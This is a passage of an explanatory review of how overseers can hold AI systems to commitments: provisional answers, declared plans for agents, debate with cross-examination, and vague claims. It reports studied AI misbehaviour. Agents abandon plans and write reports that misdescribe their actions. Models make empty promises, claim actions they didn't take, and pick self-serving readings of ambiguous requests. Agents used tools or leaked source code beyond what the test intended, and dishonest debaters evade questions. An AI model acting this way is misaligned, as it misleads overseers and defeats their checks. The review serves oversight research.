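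Signs of doubt in the text are only a rough guide. In *Reasoning Theater*, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation about half as often in responses where it was confident throughout (0.020 times per step versus 0.045). But these moments didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's reading. Scalena and colleagues also found a lot of rechecking after the answer had stopped changing.

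If the model answers first, any reasoning it writes afterwards explains an answer it has already given. The explanation can still be useful if the overseer checks its claims. For example, the overseer can check whether a hotel cost £40 more than the policy allows, however the model reached its decision. Answering first suits questions that the model can answer just as well without reasoning, and systems that must act quickly. It may also make an elaborate lie harder to prepare, because the model can't plan one in writing beforehand, but it also prevents an honest model from working through the problem in writing. An agent that takes many actions may also settle on a course before it has looked at its surroundings if it has to answer first.

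A provisional answer is safest when it comes from a separate copy of the model, because a model that can see the answer while reasoning may defend it or copy it. Garcia's experiments suggest that the answer's position matters. A wrong answer in the last line of the reasoning misled Qwen 2.5 7B 59% of the time, but the same answer in a heading above the question misled it only 2% of the time. The model hadn't written that heading itself, however, and a model might hold on more firmly to its own provisional answer. Using a separate copy avoids this problem, but the overseer then learns how the model tends to answer without reasoning, not what this particular run was going to say.

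### Comparing provisional and final answers

If the two answers differ, the reasoning may have changed the model's decision, or the difference may be due to chance. Models usually choose their words partly at random. A model that answers "reject" 70% of the time and "accept" 30% will give different answers in 42% of independent pairs, even if its reasoning has no effect. Datta and colleagues also found that answers often switched for a sentence or two and then switched back. The overseer should therefore collect several provisional and several final answers, and compare how often each decision appears in the two sets.

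Resampling can also show whether a model lost a correct answer through bad luck. *Conserved Verdicts* examined 379 points at which a small model had a correct answer partway through a maths problem. At 12 of them, the original response went on to end with a wrong answer. When the researchers generated new continuations, the model kept the correct answer 47.9% of the time from those 12 points and 98.0% of the time from the others. The 12 points were therefore unusually fragile, but the wrong answers were also partly bad luck.

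A model's written reasoning may not explain why its answer changed, even when the change is real. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning in 71 cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The two pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar as when the answers agreed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed by a statistically significant amount.

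An unchanged answer is harder still to interpret. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes a test that counts reasoning as faithful only if the model gives a different answer without it. Suppose a model suspects that an expense claim is over the limit, adds up the receipts and finds that it is. Under this test its reasoning is unfaithful, even though a lower total might have changed its decision. To check whether it would have, the overseer can edit a receipt so that the claim falls within the limit and see whether the final decision changes. If it doesn't, the model either ignored the total or never added up the receipts.

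It also matters when the overseer takes the provisional answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of them, the model had settled on the wrong option by the middle of its reasoning. In the rest, an answer taken at the halfway point could have differed from the final one or changed again before the end.

Neither the answer before the reasoning nor the one after it has to match the model's early internal decision. In five of six responses that correctly ended with "drive", Jo found that the activations pointed to "walk" just before the model wrote its recommendation. A dishonest model could also give the same false answer twice, or fake a change of mind to look thoughtful. Rewarding matching answers trains the model never to change its answer, and rewarding changes trains it to fake them.

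Asking for a probability each time avoids some of these problems. A model that goes from 55% to 95% confident that a claim should be rejected has learned something from the receipts, although its decision is "reject" both times. If the company later audits the claim, it can score each probability separately using the Brier score. The model then can't improve its expected score by misreporting either one, provided that the first doesn't affect how the company judges the second.

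## Committing to a plan before acting

An overseer can check an answer before anyone uses it, but an agent that takes many actions may do damage before anyone reviews them. If the agent declares a plan first, the overseer can approve it before the agent starts and compare it with the agent's actions afterwards.

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent's plan has five steps: back up the database, copy it to the new server, check that both copies have the same number of records, switch the website over, and delete the old copy. An overseer who reads the plan might tell the agent to keep the old copy for a month. If the agent deletes it sooner, the overseer can see the breach without having to judge the rest of the work.

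If the company writes the plan, a departure from it shows that the agent didn't follow instructions. If the agent writes it, the plan also gives some evidence of what the agent intends, and a departure may mean that its intentions changed or that the plan never described them. In either case, the plan may just be text in the agent's prompt, which the agent can ignore, or software may control which step comes next.

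To compare the plan with the agent's actions, the overseer needs a log that the agent didn't write. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The more an agent's actions diverged from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. Reports are therefore least reliable when an agent has departed furthest from its plan, which is when the overseer most needs an accurate account.

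The overseer also has to say which document counts as the plan. In 535 sessions, the agent produced both a task list and plans in prose, and the two overlapped little. The task lists usually came early and followed the user's request, while the prose plans covered only the next few steps and came after the agent had read some code.

### Following a plan someone else wrote

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 attempts to fix reported bugs, made with four models and eight versions of the instructions. Under the standard plan, the agent was supposed to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. Nothing forced the agent to follow the plan. The other versions removed the plan, left out a phase, added phases, changed the order, or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

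The compliance score combines three fractions:

- the share of planned phases that occurred
- the share that occurred in the right order
- the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that were either in the plan or in the run, which penalises extra phases

The score is the cube root of their product. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits without any testing gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for a score of 0.63. One that goes through all four phases but starts writing its test before looking at the code gets 1, 0.75 and 1, for a score of 0.91. The first agent never tested its patch, though 0.63 may sound like fairly good compliance. A phase also counts if it happens only once, so even a poor test gets credit.

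With reminders every five steps, the average scores were:

| Model | Bug fixed | Bug not fixed | Typical departure from the standard plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.91 | Adds extra phases |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.83 | Skips phases or changes their order |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 | Skips the reproduction test, especially on easy bugs |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 | Skips phases and changes their order |

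Reminders raised compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other three models, but all four fixed more bugs. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept agents from straying, for example into unrelated directories, which the compliance score wouldn't necessarily reflect.

Low compliance isn't always a bad sign. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test when the bug report already contained enough information, and followed the plan more closely on harder bugs. But on a second, more difficult set of only 31 problems, compliance fell by an average of 13% across the models.

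#### Why a poor plan can be worse than none

All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan, but leaving out a phase did more harm than removing the whole plan. With no plan, the models fell back on habits from training, which for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small were close to the standard plan. When the plan left out only the reproduction test, these two models wrote such tests less consistently than with no plan, apparently because they treated the omission as an instruction to skip the test. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it submitted faulty patches that it would otherwise have corrected.

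DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, but this is weaker evidence about planning. In 349 cases without the reproduction phase, it kept writing tool calls in the wrong format until the run ended. It did the same in 413 cases when the plan only added a summary at the end, so almost any change to its instructions may have caused these errors.

Even the standard plan sometimes kept an agent from fixing a bug. GPT-5 mini fixed 34 bugs only when it worked without a plan. That number fell to four when the researchers counted only bugs with consistent results across repeated runs, but for Devstral-small it fell only from 28 to 16. In the cases they inspected, the agent wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing its patch without passing the test.

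Before approving a plan, an overseer should look for missing checks as well as dangerous steps. If the database plan doesn't mention counting records, an agent that would normally have counted them may not do so.

### Following a plan the agent declared

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on four sets of tasks. In one condition, the agent wrote a plan, received it back as text and chose its actions one at a time. In another, software carried out the plan and controlled the order of its steps.

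For the plans given as text, a program checked whether every step it could match to an action happened in the declared order. Extra actions in between didn't count against the agent. The ranges cover the three models:

| Tasks | Runs that kept to the declared plan |
|---|---|
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% |
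| Using websites (WebArena) | 42–68% |

Agents kept to longer plans less often. On household chores, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven.

These percentages are rough. Two people judged whether the agent had kept to its plan in 100 of the household runs, and they disagreed on 29. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. An overseer who penalises departures from a plan would need plans clear enough for people to agree on what counts as a departure.

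A plan's apparent quality was also a poor predictor of whether it would work. A language model rated plans for household chores from 0 to 3 without seeing how they turned out, and the correlation between rating and success never exceeded 0.181. Plan approval may therefore be more useful for ruling out particular actions, such as deleting the old database, than for predicting whether the agent will succeed.

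#### What enforcement adds

Oota and colleagues report that enforcing the plan's structure raised DeepSeek-V4's success on household chores from 48% to 92%. But the 92% comes from a method called search, which tries up to four plans, each from a fresh start, and keeps the run that a judge likes best. A company can't try four ways of deleting its database. A more relevant comparison is between a plan given as text, a fixed plan that software carries out unchanged, and a plan that the agent can revise after each step:

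| Tasks | Model | Plan as text | Fixed plan, enforced | Enforced, with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6 | 22.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma 4 | 12.6% | 24.7% | 17.0% |
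| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 33.8% | 36.4% | 31.5% |
| WebArena | Gemma 4 | 30.4% | 29.0% | 36.4% |

The fixed plan beat the text version in seven of these nine cases, and replanning beat the fixed plan in six. Some of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Results were also mixed on Mind2Web, where agents rarely succeeded. Since neither rule is reliably better at completing tasks, an overseer can choose between them mainly by how much damage a wrong action could do.

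#### How replanning affects adherence

The researchers also measured adherence, meaning how much of its plan an agent completed. A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 based on its log. A score of 3 meant the agent had completed nearly all the important steps, 2 meant most of them, 1 a small portion and 0 none. If the agent had explicitly revised its plan, the model used the revised version.

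The rubric follows *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores adherence to the plan separately from the plan's quality, since an agent can faithfully carry out a plan that doesn't solve the problem. The paper also counts replanned steps as part of the plan.

Judging an agent by its latest plan is fair when the agent meets an unexpected obstacle, but it also makes high adherence easy to achieve. An agent that dropped the record-counting step from its database plan just before reaching it could still get a perfect adherence score. In a separate count of completed steps on household chores, agents that could replan finished 100% of their planned steps with all three models, yet succeeded at only 55–66% of the tasks. Agents with fixed plans finished 86–93% of their steps.

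The overseer should therefore keep the approved plan and compare the log with both that plan and the latest version. It can also assess whether the revision was sensible. Jia and colleagues' plan-quality judge, for example, checks whether an agent's new plan deals with whatever prompted the change.

### Settling on a course too early

An agent can also settle on one interpretation of a task without declaring it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, call this premature commitment only if it prevents a useful revision. Overseers don't impose this kind of commitment, or the early internal decisions that probes detect before a model reasons.

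Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions using a search tool, ten times each, under three conditions. In the control condition, the agent continued as normal. In the filler condition, the researchers inserted neutral text at the third step. In the commitment condition, they inserted an instruction of the same length to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. The agent's history before the third step was the same in all three conditions.

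| Measure | Control | Filler | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in number of steps (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Unique action sequences, as a share of runs | 25.0% | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| Similarity of activations across runs at step 4 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The instruction to commit reduced variation in the number of steps across the agent's runs by 28% compared with the filler. The 15% reduction compared with the control wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction didn't improve accuracy.

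Settling early is reasonable if the agent has already found the answer. It is a mistake if the agent then ignores evidence that should change its mind, which was not observed in the experiment. Much of the similarity between runs also came from the agent reading the same documents each time.

Activations were about as similar on questions the agent consistently got wrong (0.932) as on those it usually got right (0.903). This comparison used a strict rule for matching answers, under which the agent was right about 70% of the time. The table above uses a looser rule, under which the control was right 92.3% of the time. Some answers counted as wrong may therefore have been right but worded differently, which would make the comparison less informative.

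A more direct test would be to give the agent evidence against its plan after it has settled on one. For example, a researcher could tell the database agent, once it has started copying, that the new server is in a country where the company may not store customer data. An agent that carried on would have committed prematurely. Mehta and Datta advise against approving consequential actions on the basis of an agent's consistency unless there is also an independent check that the agent is right.

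### Predicting the result of each action

A plan usually says what the agent will do, but the agent can also commit to what it expects to happen. Wu (2026), in *Kepler*, describes a system that uses such predictions to decide when a plan should stop. It plays the games in ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent has to work out each game's rules and goal for itself. It works as follows:

1. The agent writes a program that predicts how the screen will change after any action.
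2. It tests the program against the log of its earlier actions.
3. It uses the program to plan a series of actions.
4. Before each action, a tool runs the program to get a prediction.
5. The tool takes the action and compares the result with the prediction. If they differ, it cancels the rest of the plan and shows the agent what the program got wrong.

Suppose the agent plans ten pushes to move a block to an exit, and predicts that each will move the block one square. On the fourth push, the block hits a wall that the agent had mistaken for floor, and doesn't move. Kepler cancels the remaining six pushes, because the agent planned them expecting the block to be one square further on.

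The agent can leave areas it doesn't understand or care about, such as a status bar, out of its predictions, so that a harmless change there doesn't cancel a good plan. If it predicts nothing, the action still goes ahead, but the log marks it as unverified. If the program crashes, the action goes ahead with a warning. An agent could therefore avoid cancellations by predicting very little, so an overseer would need to track how much each prediction covers.

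#### What Kepler's results leave open

Kepler scored 100 on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5, but nobody knows how much Kepler itself contributed. Wu tried to compare it with agents that lacked its tools, but all six found the tools elsewhere on the disk and used them, which ruined the comparison. A much simpler system, a standard coding agent with an 11-line prompt, scored 96.2.

Accurate predictions also don't show that an agent is playing honestly or has a good plan. One agent found a game's source code, read all 2,172 lines and scored 100 with no wrong predictions. When Wu ran the game again without the leaked code, the score was 46.91. In another game, the agent's notes recorded a program that reproduced 4,655 of 4,670 past changes but lacked a rule needed for the last level. The agent reported searching about 410 million configurations without finding a solution.

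Stricter control didn't always help. Wu added several rules to an early version of the agent, and its average score fell from 97.78 to 94.01. Two of the rules had conflicting conditions that left the agent stuck. Turning some of the hard limits into warnings recovered 2.5 points. Each version played each game only once, so part of these changes in score may be due to chance.

#### Adapting the design to real tasks

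In the database example, the agent could predict that the new server will hold 48,210 records after copying. If it holds 48,195, the mismatch would cancel the switch and the deletion. This is a much better safeguard than a plan to just "check the copy".

But Kepler compares a prediction with the result after the action, which is too late if the action was deleting the only good copy. By default, it also lets unpredicted actions proceed. This is reasonable in a game, where the agent can start again, but the software should block an irreversible action unless the agent has made a prediction and the steps the action depends on have turned out as expected.

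### Promises an agent has no means to keep

Some plans contain steps that the agent can't carry out. Suppose the database agent says it will watch the website for a day after the switch and restore the old database if errors increase. If the agent runs only when someone sends it a message, it can't keep watch, and an overseer who approved the switch because of that promise is relying on a safeguard that doesn't exist.

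In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study promises that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. The agent may lack the necessary tool, may not be running at the right time, or may be promising something on behalf of a person it can't contact. An overseer can spot the problem before approving the plan, because the problem depends only on how the developer set up the agent. An agent with the right tool can still fail to use it, for example by promising to send a reminder at 9 am and never scheduling one.

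The researchers gave models 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent. Four open-weight models with 8–14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of responses and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%, though it was also the judge and so graded its own answers.

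The true rate for the smaller models may be lower than 45.9%, because the judge sometimes flagged responses that people considered acceptable. Discounting all such cases, without adding failures the judge missed, gives 31.5%. The researchers wrote about half of the requests themselves. On requests adapted from voice-assistant commands, the failure rate was 26.2%.

When the smaller models had a scheduling tool, they failed in 14.8% of responses. Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies on these models:

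| Remedy | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with scheduler | Change in refusals of feasible requests, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can't do | −20.9 points | −0.1 points | +1.9 points |
| Also tell it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 points | −4.4 points | +8.8 points |
| Check each reply and rewrite those that fail | −42.5 points | −12.5 points | +0.8 points |

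Rewriting worked best, but it only removes the false promise, so the user still doesn't get a reminder. An overseer reviewing a plan could instead require the agent to set up every later safeguard before it starts. The database agent would have to schedule its error check and show the confirmation before switching the website over.

### What to do when the plan no longer fits

An agent often learns something partway through a task that its plan didn't cover. The overseer can require strict execution, require approval for each deviation, or let the agent replan as long as it logs the reason. None of these studies tested human approval of deviations, so the case for it depends on rough estimates of how burdensome it would be.

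| Rule | Main benefit | Main risk | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict execution | The agent does only what the overseer approved | The plan may be wrong for the situation | Short sequences that the agent has rehearsed on a copy |
| Approval of each deviation | A person decides before anything new happens | Too many requests, which people approve without reading | Irreversible actions |
| Replanning with a logged reason | The agent can deal with surprises quickly | The overseer learns of a mistake only afterwards | Reversible actions |

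Software that executes a plan strictly must still be able to stop. If the backup fails and the software carries on, it may delete the company's only good copy. Each step therefore needs a condition that must hold before it runs. In Kepler's final scored attempts, the agent writes the whole sequence first. Software then executes it without consulting the model, but halts if it detects a wrong prediction. The agent then gets up to three chances to repair the sequence.

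Requiring approval for every deviation would interrupt most tasks. About 75–88% of the bug-fixing runs that Oota and colleagues studied didn't keep to the declared plan. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would be much less work. Of the 355,942 actions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a directory and its contents. That would mean about one approval request for every five sessions. The list covered only certain commands, so an overseer would need to add other actions, such as sending emails or making payments.

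For reversible actions, the agent can replan and continue. The log should contain the old plan, the new one and the result that prompted the change. Software should copy that result from the tool's output, since the agent's account of it may be wrong. The overseer can review the change later and undo it if necessary.

Some actions are reversible only for a while. The company can easily switch its website back to the old database in the first minute, but switching back after a day would lose every order placed since the switch. The agent could therefore choose its own way of copying the data, but should ask before changing how or when it makes the switch.

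An approved plan shouldn't automatically authorise an irreversible step at the end. For example, the overseer may have agreed to let the agent delete an old database, assuming it would compare the number of records first. If the agent ran a different check instead, it should ask again before deleting anything.

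## How vague commitments escape checking

An agent might promise to "make sure the data is safe" before it deletes the old database. It can probably claim to have kept that promise whatever it does next. The overseer has a log and a penalty for breaches, but nothing in the log would clearly count as one.

Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which two people who understood a physics question argued before a judge who didn't, one defending the right answer and the other a worse one. A typical question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

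At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. This format didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. In one debate, the honest player asked whether the water level would still be the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest player asked what "the density varying" meant, then demanded an explanation of something else.

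When the team tried stricter formats, including precommitment, dishonest debaters committed to a claim and then reinterpreted it whenever someone challenged it. In an interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Barnes recalls wanting debaters to write down every claim they might need and then argue only by referring to that list. But an opponent could take the debate in so many directions that nobody could have written a long enough list.

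### Two readings of one claim

Suppose a liar argues for Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. One reading of X is true but doesn't imply Y, and the other implies Y but is false. If the opponent disputes that X is true, the liar defends the first reading. If the opponent disputes that X implies Y, the liar switches to the second. Each defence is sound by itself, so a judge who looks only at the disputed step sees nothing wrong.

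The debater who claimed that there are five primes up to 10 was doing this with the word "between". Every precise reading of that word breaks the argument somewhere:

| Interval that includes 5 | Primes between 0 and 5 (claimed: three) | Primes between 5 and 10 (claimed: two) | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The second count |
| Upper only | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The first count |
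| Both | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | The total, which counts 5 twice |
| Neither | 2, 3 | 7 | Both counts |

The argument survives only until somebody makes the debater choose a row.

An opponent could do that here with one question, but the physics debates were harder. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice without the air, and even then the total amount of displaced water may not increase. "Displacement" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. A debater with 250 characters per argument can't resolve these ambiguities and also make a point.

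### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to deal with these arguments. The opponent questions a copy of the debater that has seen nothing said after the statement, so the copy can't tell which part of the argument the opponent plans to attack. If the copy always gives the same meaning, the opponent attacks whichever part that meaning makes false. If it gives different meanings when asked again, the opponent shows the judge the contradictory answers.

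In the iceberg debate, the question would be whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers only the ice or also the air. If the copy answers "only the ice", the opponent points out that the total displacement need not have increased. If it answers "the ice and the air", the opponent points out that the air escaped instead of sinking lower.

This questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote. It serves the same purpose as Barnes's impossible list, because a debater has to answer as if it had fixed the details of its argument at the start. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a more direct version, in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask the opponent to commit to whether a proposition is true or false.

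The rules let a debater ask copies of its opponent the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the copies pick between two meanings at random, the chance that all ten answers agree is 0.2%. If they give one meaning 90% of the time, the chance rises to 35%. But letting the opponent choose which answer to show can hurt an honest debater. If an honest debater's copies misspeak 2% of the time, an opponent who asks ten times has an 18% chance of getting at least one slip to quote. A judge who saw all ten answers could tell a slip from a liar's changing answers.

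### Holding an AI to more than it can write down

Cross-examination also increases what debate can verify in theory. Without it, debates can settle problems in PSPACE but nothing harder, because the judge reads a short transcript and a computer could find the best moves by trying every possible transcript in turn, reusing the same memory. With cross-examination, debates can settle any problem in NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time.

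A colouring puzzle shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose a short program defines a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points by computing whether any two are linked, and an AI claims that three colours are enough to colour every point so that linked points never match. The colouring is too large to write out, but the opponent can ask one copy of the AI for the colour of a point and another copy for the colour of a point linked to it. If no valid colouring exists, any fixed colouring the AI uses must give at least one linked pair the same colour, and the judge only has to check that pair. If the AI has no fixed colouring, its copies will contradict each other when asked about the same point.

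The opponent still has to know which pair to ask about, and the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that with realistic limits, debates can verify only problems in a much smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are problems for which the judge could check a complete written argument of manageable length, with some help from random sampling. Cross-examination therefore doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because it can establish what a liar meant by each step but not which step is wrong.

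The proof also assumes that each debater can predict how the other's copies will answer. A reader of *Writeup* objected that two copies of a model might each study their own side of the question and know little about the other's. One respondent suggested letting the debaters share activations as well as weights, but acknowledged that such details were still uncertain.

Training could also be unstable, because a debater has to agree with its own earlier copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of it. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, where partners can't coordinate in secret but lose if their moves differ. They think this game has no equilibrium.

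### Cross-examining people

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team designed two substitutes for doing so. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about an earlier statement can return to that point in the debate. The opponent confirms what the statement meant, and the two replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever.

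In the second, each debater has a partner who waits outside. If a debater suspects that the opponent has changed the meaning of a statement, the opponent's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to that statement, and answers the same question as the opponent. The challenger's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the opponent's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for the challenger. If the opponent has been consistent, the answers should look alike and the guess should be no better than chance.

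The researchers hadn't tested this version, and readers quickly found problems with it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose would gain from making a groundless challenge. One reader suggested asking yes-or-no questions and letting the challenger win whenever the two answers differ. But the partners could agree to say "yes" to everything, and a challenger could ask something so obscure that even honest partners would give different answers.

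### Consistent evasion

Barnes and colleagues identify evasion as the main threat to cross-examination. A debater might answer every question so vaguely that its answers neither contradict each other nor expose a particular step. For instance, when asked whether a claim is true, it could reply that the claim is badly framed and that "true" and "false" don't apply. They respond that a debater needs specific claims to reach its conclusion. If it won't say whether a claim is true, the opponent can quote that refusal as soon as the debater tries to rely on the claim.

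This works only if the judge recognises the refusal, and automated judges can be bad at that. In a 2026 competition, research teams built systems to classify how directly politicians answer questions. One politician, asked whether there was a specific target for reducing violence, replied, "Enough for the Government to succeed." *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that its system classified this as a clear reply, probably because it sounds assertive. The system in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which prompts a language model to reason in steps, identified only 19% of the answers that dodged the question entirely. The human labellers also disagreed about some of the answers it appeared to get wrong.

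### Why banning vagueness fails

A rule that debaters lose if they say anything ambiguous would also disqualify honest debaters, who have the same character limit and have to explain the same unfamiliar concepts. Breaking an argument into small pieces makes this worse by removing the context that made each piece clear. Some statements have no clear truth value, such as "the King of France is bald" when France has no king. Barnes and Christiano therefore had their judges decide which of two answers was better, instead of whether a claim was true.

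Honest uncertainty can also look like evasion. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones when nobody had asked them to state their confidence. An overseer who rejected every hedged answer would throw out one right answer in nine and still accept three-quarters of the wrong ones. When questions left out necessary context, the models stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information first in only 27 of 471 answers.

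Models may well detect such gaps. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that they can identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but otherwise almost always answer it without mentioning the ambiguity. Punishing hedges would probably discourage the few warnings models give. It might also penalise direct answers, because the Duluth system sometimes misclassified short, blunt replies as hedging.

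### When a sender gains from being vague

In Crawford and Sobel's economic model of cheap talk, a sender may be vague because the receiver wouldn't believe anything more precise. Suppose an AI knows what fraction of a task it has finished, and every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The overseer wants an accurate estimate, and the AI wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. The most informative reports they can sustain are "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. The overseer's best estimates are then 0.15 and 0.65. An AI that has finished exactly 0.3 of the task would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either report.

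If the AI wants the estimate to be b too high, the dividing line between the two words is at 1/2 − 2b. At b = 0.25 the line reaches zero, and the AI's reports carry no information. Under the usual assumption that both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, the AI is also worse off on average than if it could bind itself to report exact figures. With b = 0.1, exact reports would still leave the estimate 0.1 below the one the AI wants, but they would avoid the larger errors that come from having only two words. A commitment backed by a reliable check can therefore benefit both sides.

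The incentives change if the overseer can prove a statement false but can't punish a vague one. Suppose an agent's code passes 62 of 100 tests, and it reports that the code "passes at least half". If the overseer treats this as 50, the agent would do better to say 62. The same is true for any score above 50, so only an agent whose code passes exactly 50 has no reason to give the number. The economists Grossman and Milgrom independently published versions of this argument in 1981. An overseer can apply it by assuming the worst result consistent with each vague claim. This is unfair to an AI that doesn't know the number, and an AI with bad results can pretend not to know.

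People don't always read vague claims so sceptically. In *Hiding an inconvenient truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) had pairs of people play a game in which only the first player knew how valuable it was to contribute to a shared project. When the value was intermediate, the first player had a reason to hide it. Players who had to give a precise value often exaggerated. Those who could be vague used vague messages for intermediate values but not for high ones. The second players could have inferred the value from the vagueness, but they didn't seem to.

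### Language models and convenient readings

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether models choose the reading of an ambiguous request that suits their goal. The researchers told a model to keep as many of its objects as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked what the user wanted, it always answered more than one, so it hadn't misunderstood the request.

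A second experiment used rules whose conditions could be grouped in two ways. In one card game, a player scores 10 points if the card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. The model holds a black, heart-shaped card with an H. The card scores 10 if the H is enough by itself, but 90 if the card must also be diamond-shaped. In its reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set out both readings and argued for the second because it gave more points.

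The researchers also tested each rule with the two scores swapped, so that a model that always used the same grouping would gain nothing on average. The stronger models tended to gain, but even the largest gain, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far below the maximum. These models are now old. Their instructions gave them the conflicting goal, so the results show an ability more than an inclination. An overseer who leaves a loophole in a commitment should still expect a capable model to be able to find it.

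Training can also make a model vaguer without anyone telling it to be vague. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a model to write long descriptions of images. When another model gave each description a single overall score, the descriptions became shorter, with fewer false claims but more missing facts. The researchers then scored individual claims and varied the penalty for serious errors. Moving from equal penalties for all errors to the heaviest penalties for serious ones reduced the average number of false claims per description from 2.18 to 1.32, but raised the average number of missing facts from 0.49 to 0.92. An overseer who punishes only false statements can expect the same shift towards saying less.

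### What happened when scientists registered their plans

Preregistration is the closest human equivalent of a precommitment requirement with a public record. Scientists register their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing their data, so they can't pick whichever analysis gives the result they want. But a plan to "exclude outliers" still lets them choose which participants to exclude once the results are in.

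*Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) compared 53 plans written on a detailed form with 53 written on a form that gave little guidance. The detailed form, which also came with a review for completeness, left researchers less room to choose their analysis later, but neither form removed that freedom entirely. The people rating the plans agreed on how many hypotheses a plan contained only 14% of the time, and readers who can't agree on the number of predictions can't reliably count how many came true.

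Researchers who register a plan in advance often depart from it without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality* (2021), Claesen, Gomes and colleagues checked 27 studies from articles that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two studies followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation, 15 disclosed some and nine disclosed none. Many of the deviations concerned the sample size, the rules for excluding data or the statistical analysis. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), a review of 300 psychology studies, van den Akker and colleagues found that plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed deviations were again common.

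These researchers had volunteered to register their plans, and many deviations may have been sensible or accidental. The findings still suggest that an overseer should give an AI a form with specific questions instead of a blank page, and have someone else compare the result with the commitment.

### Words for probabilities

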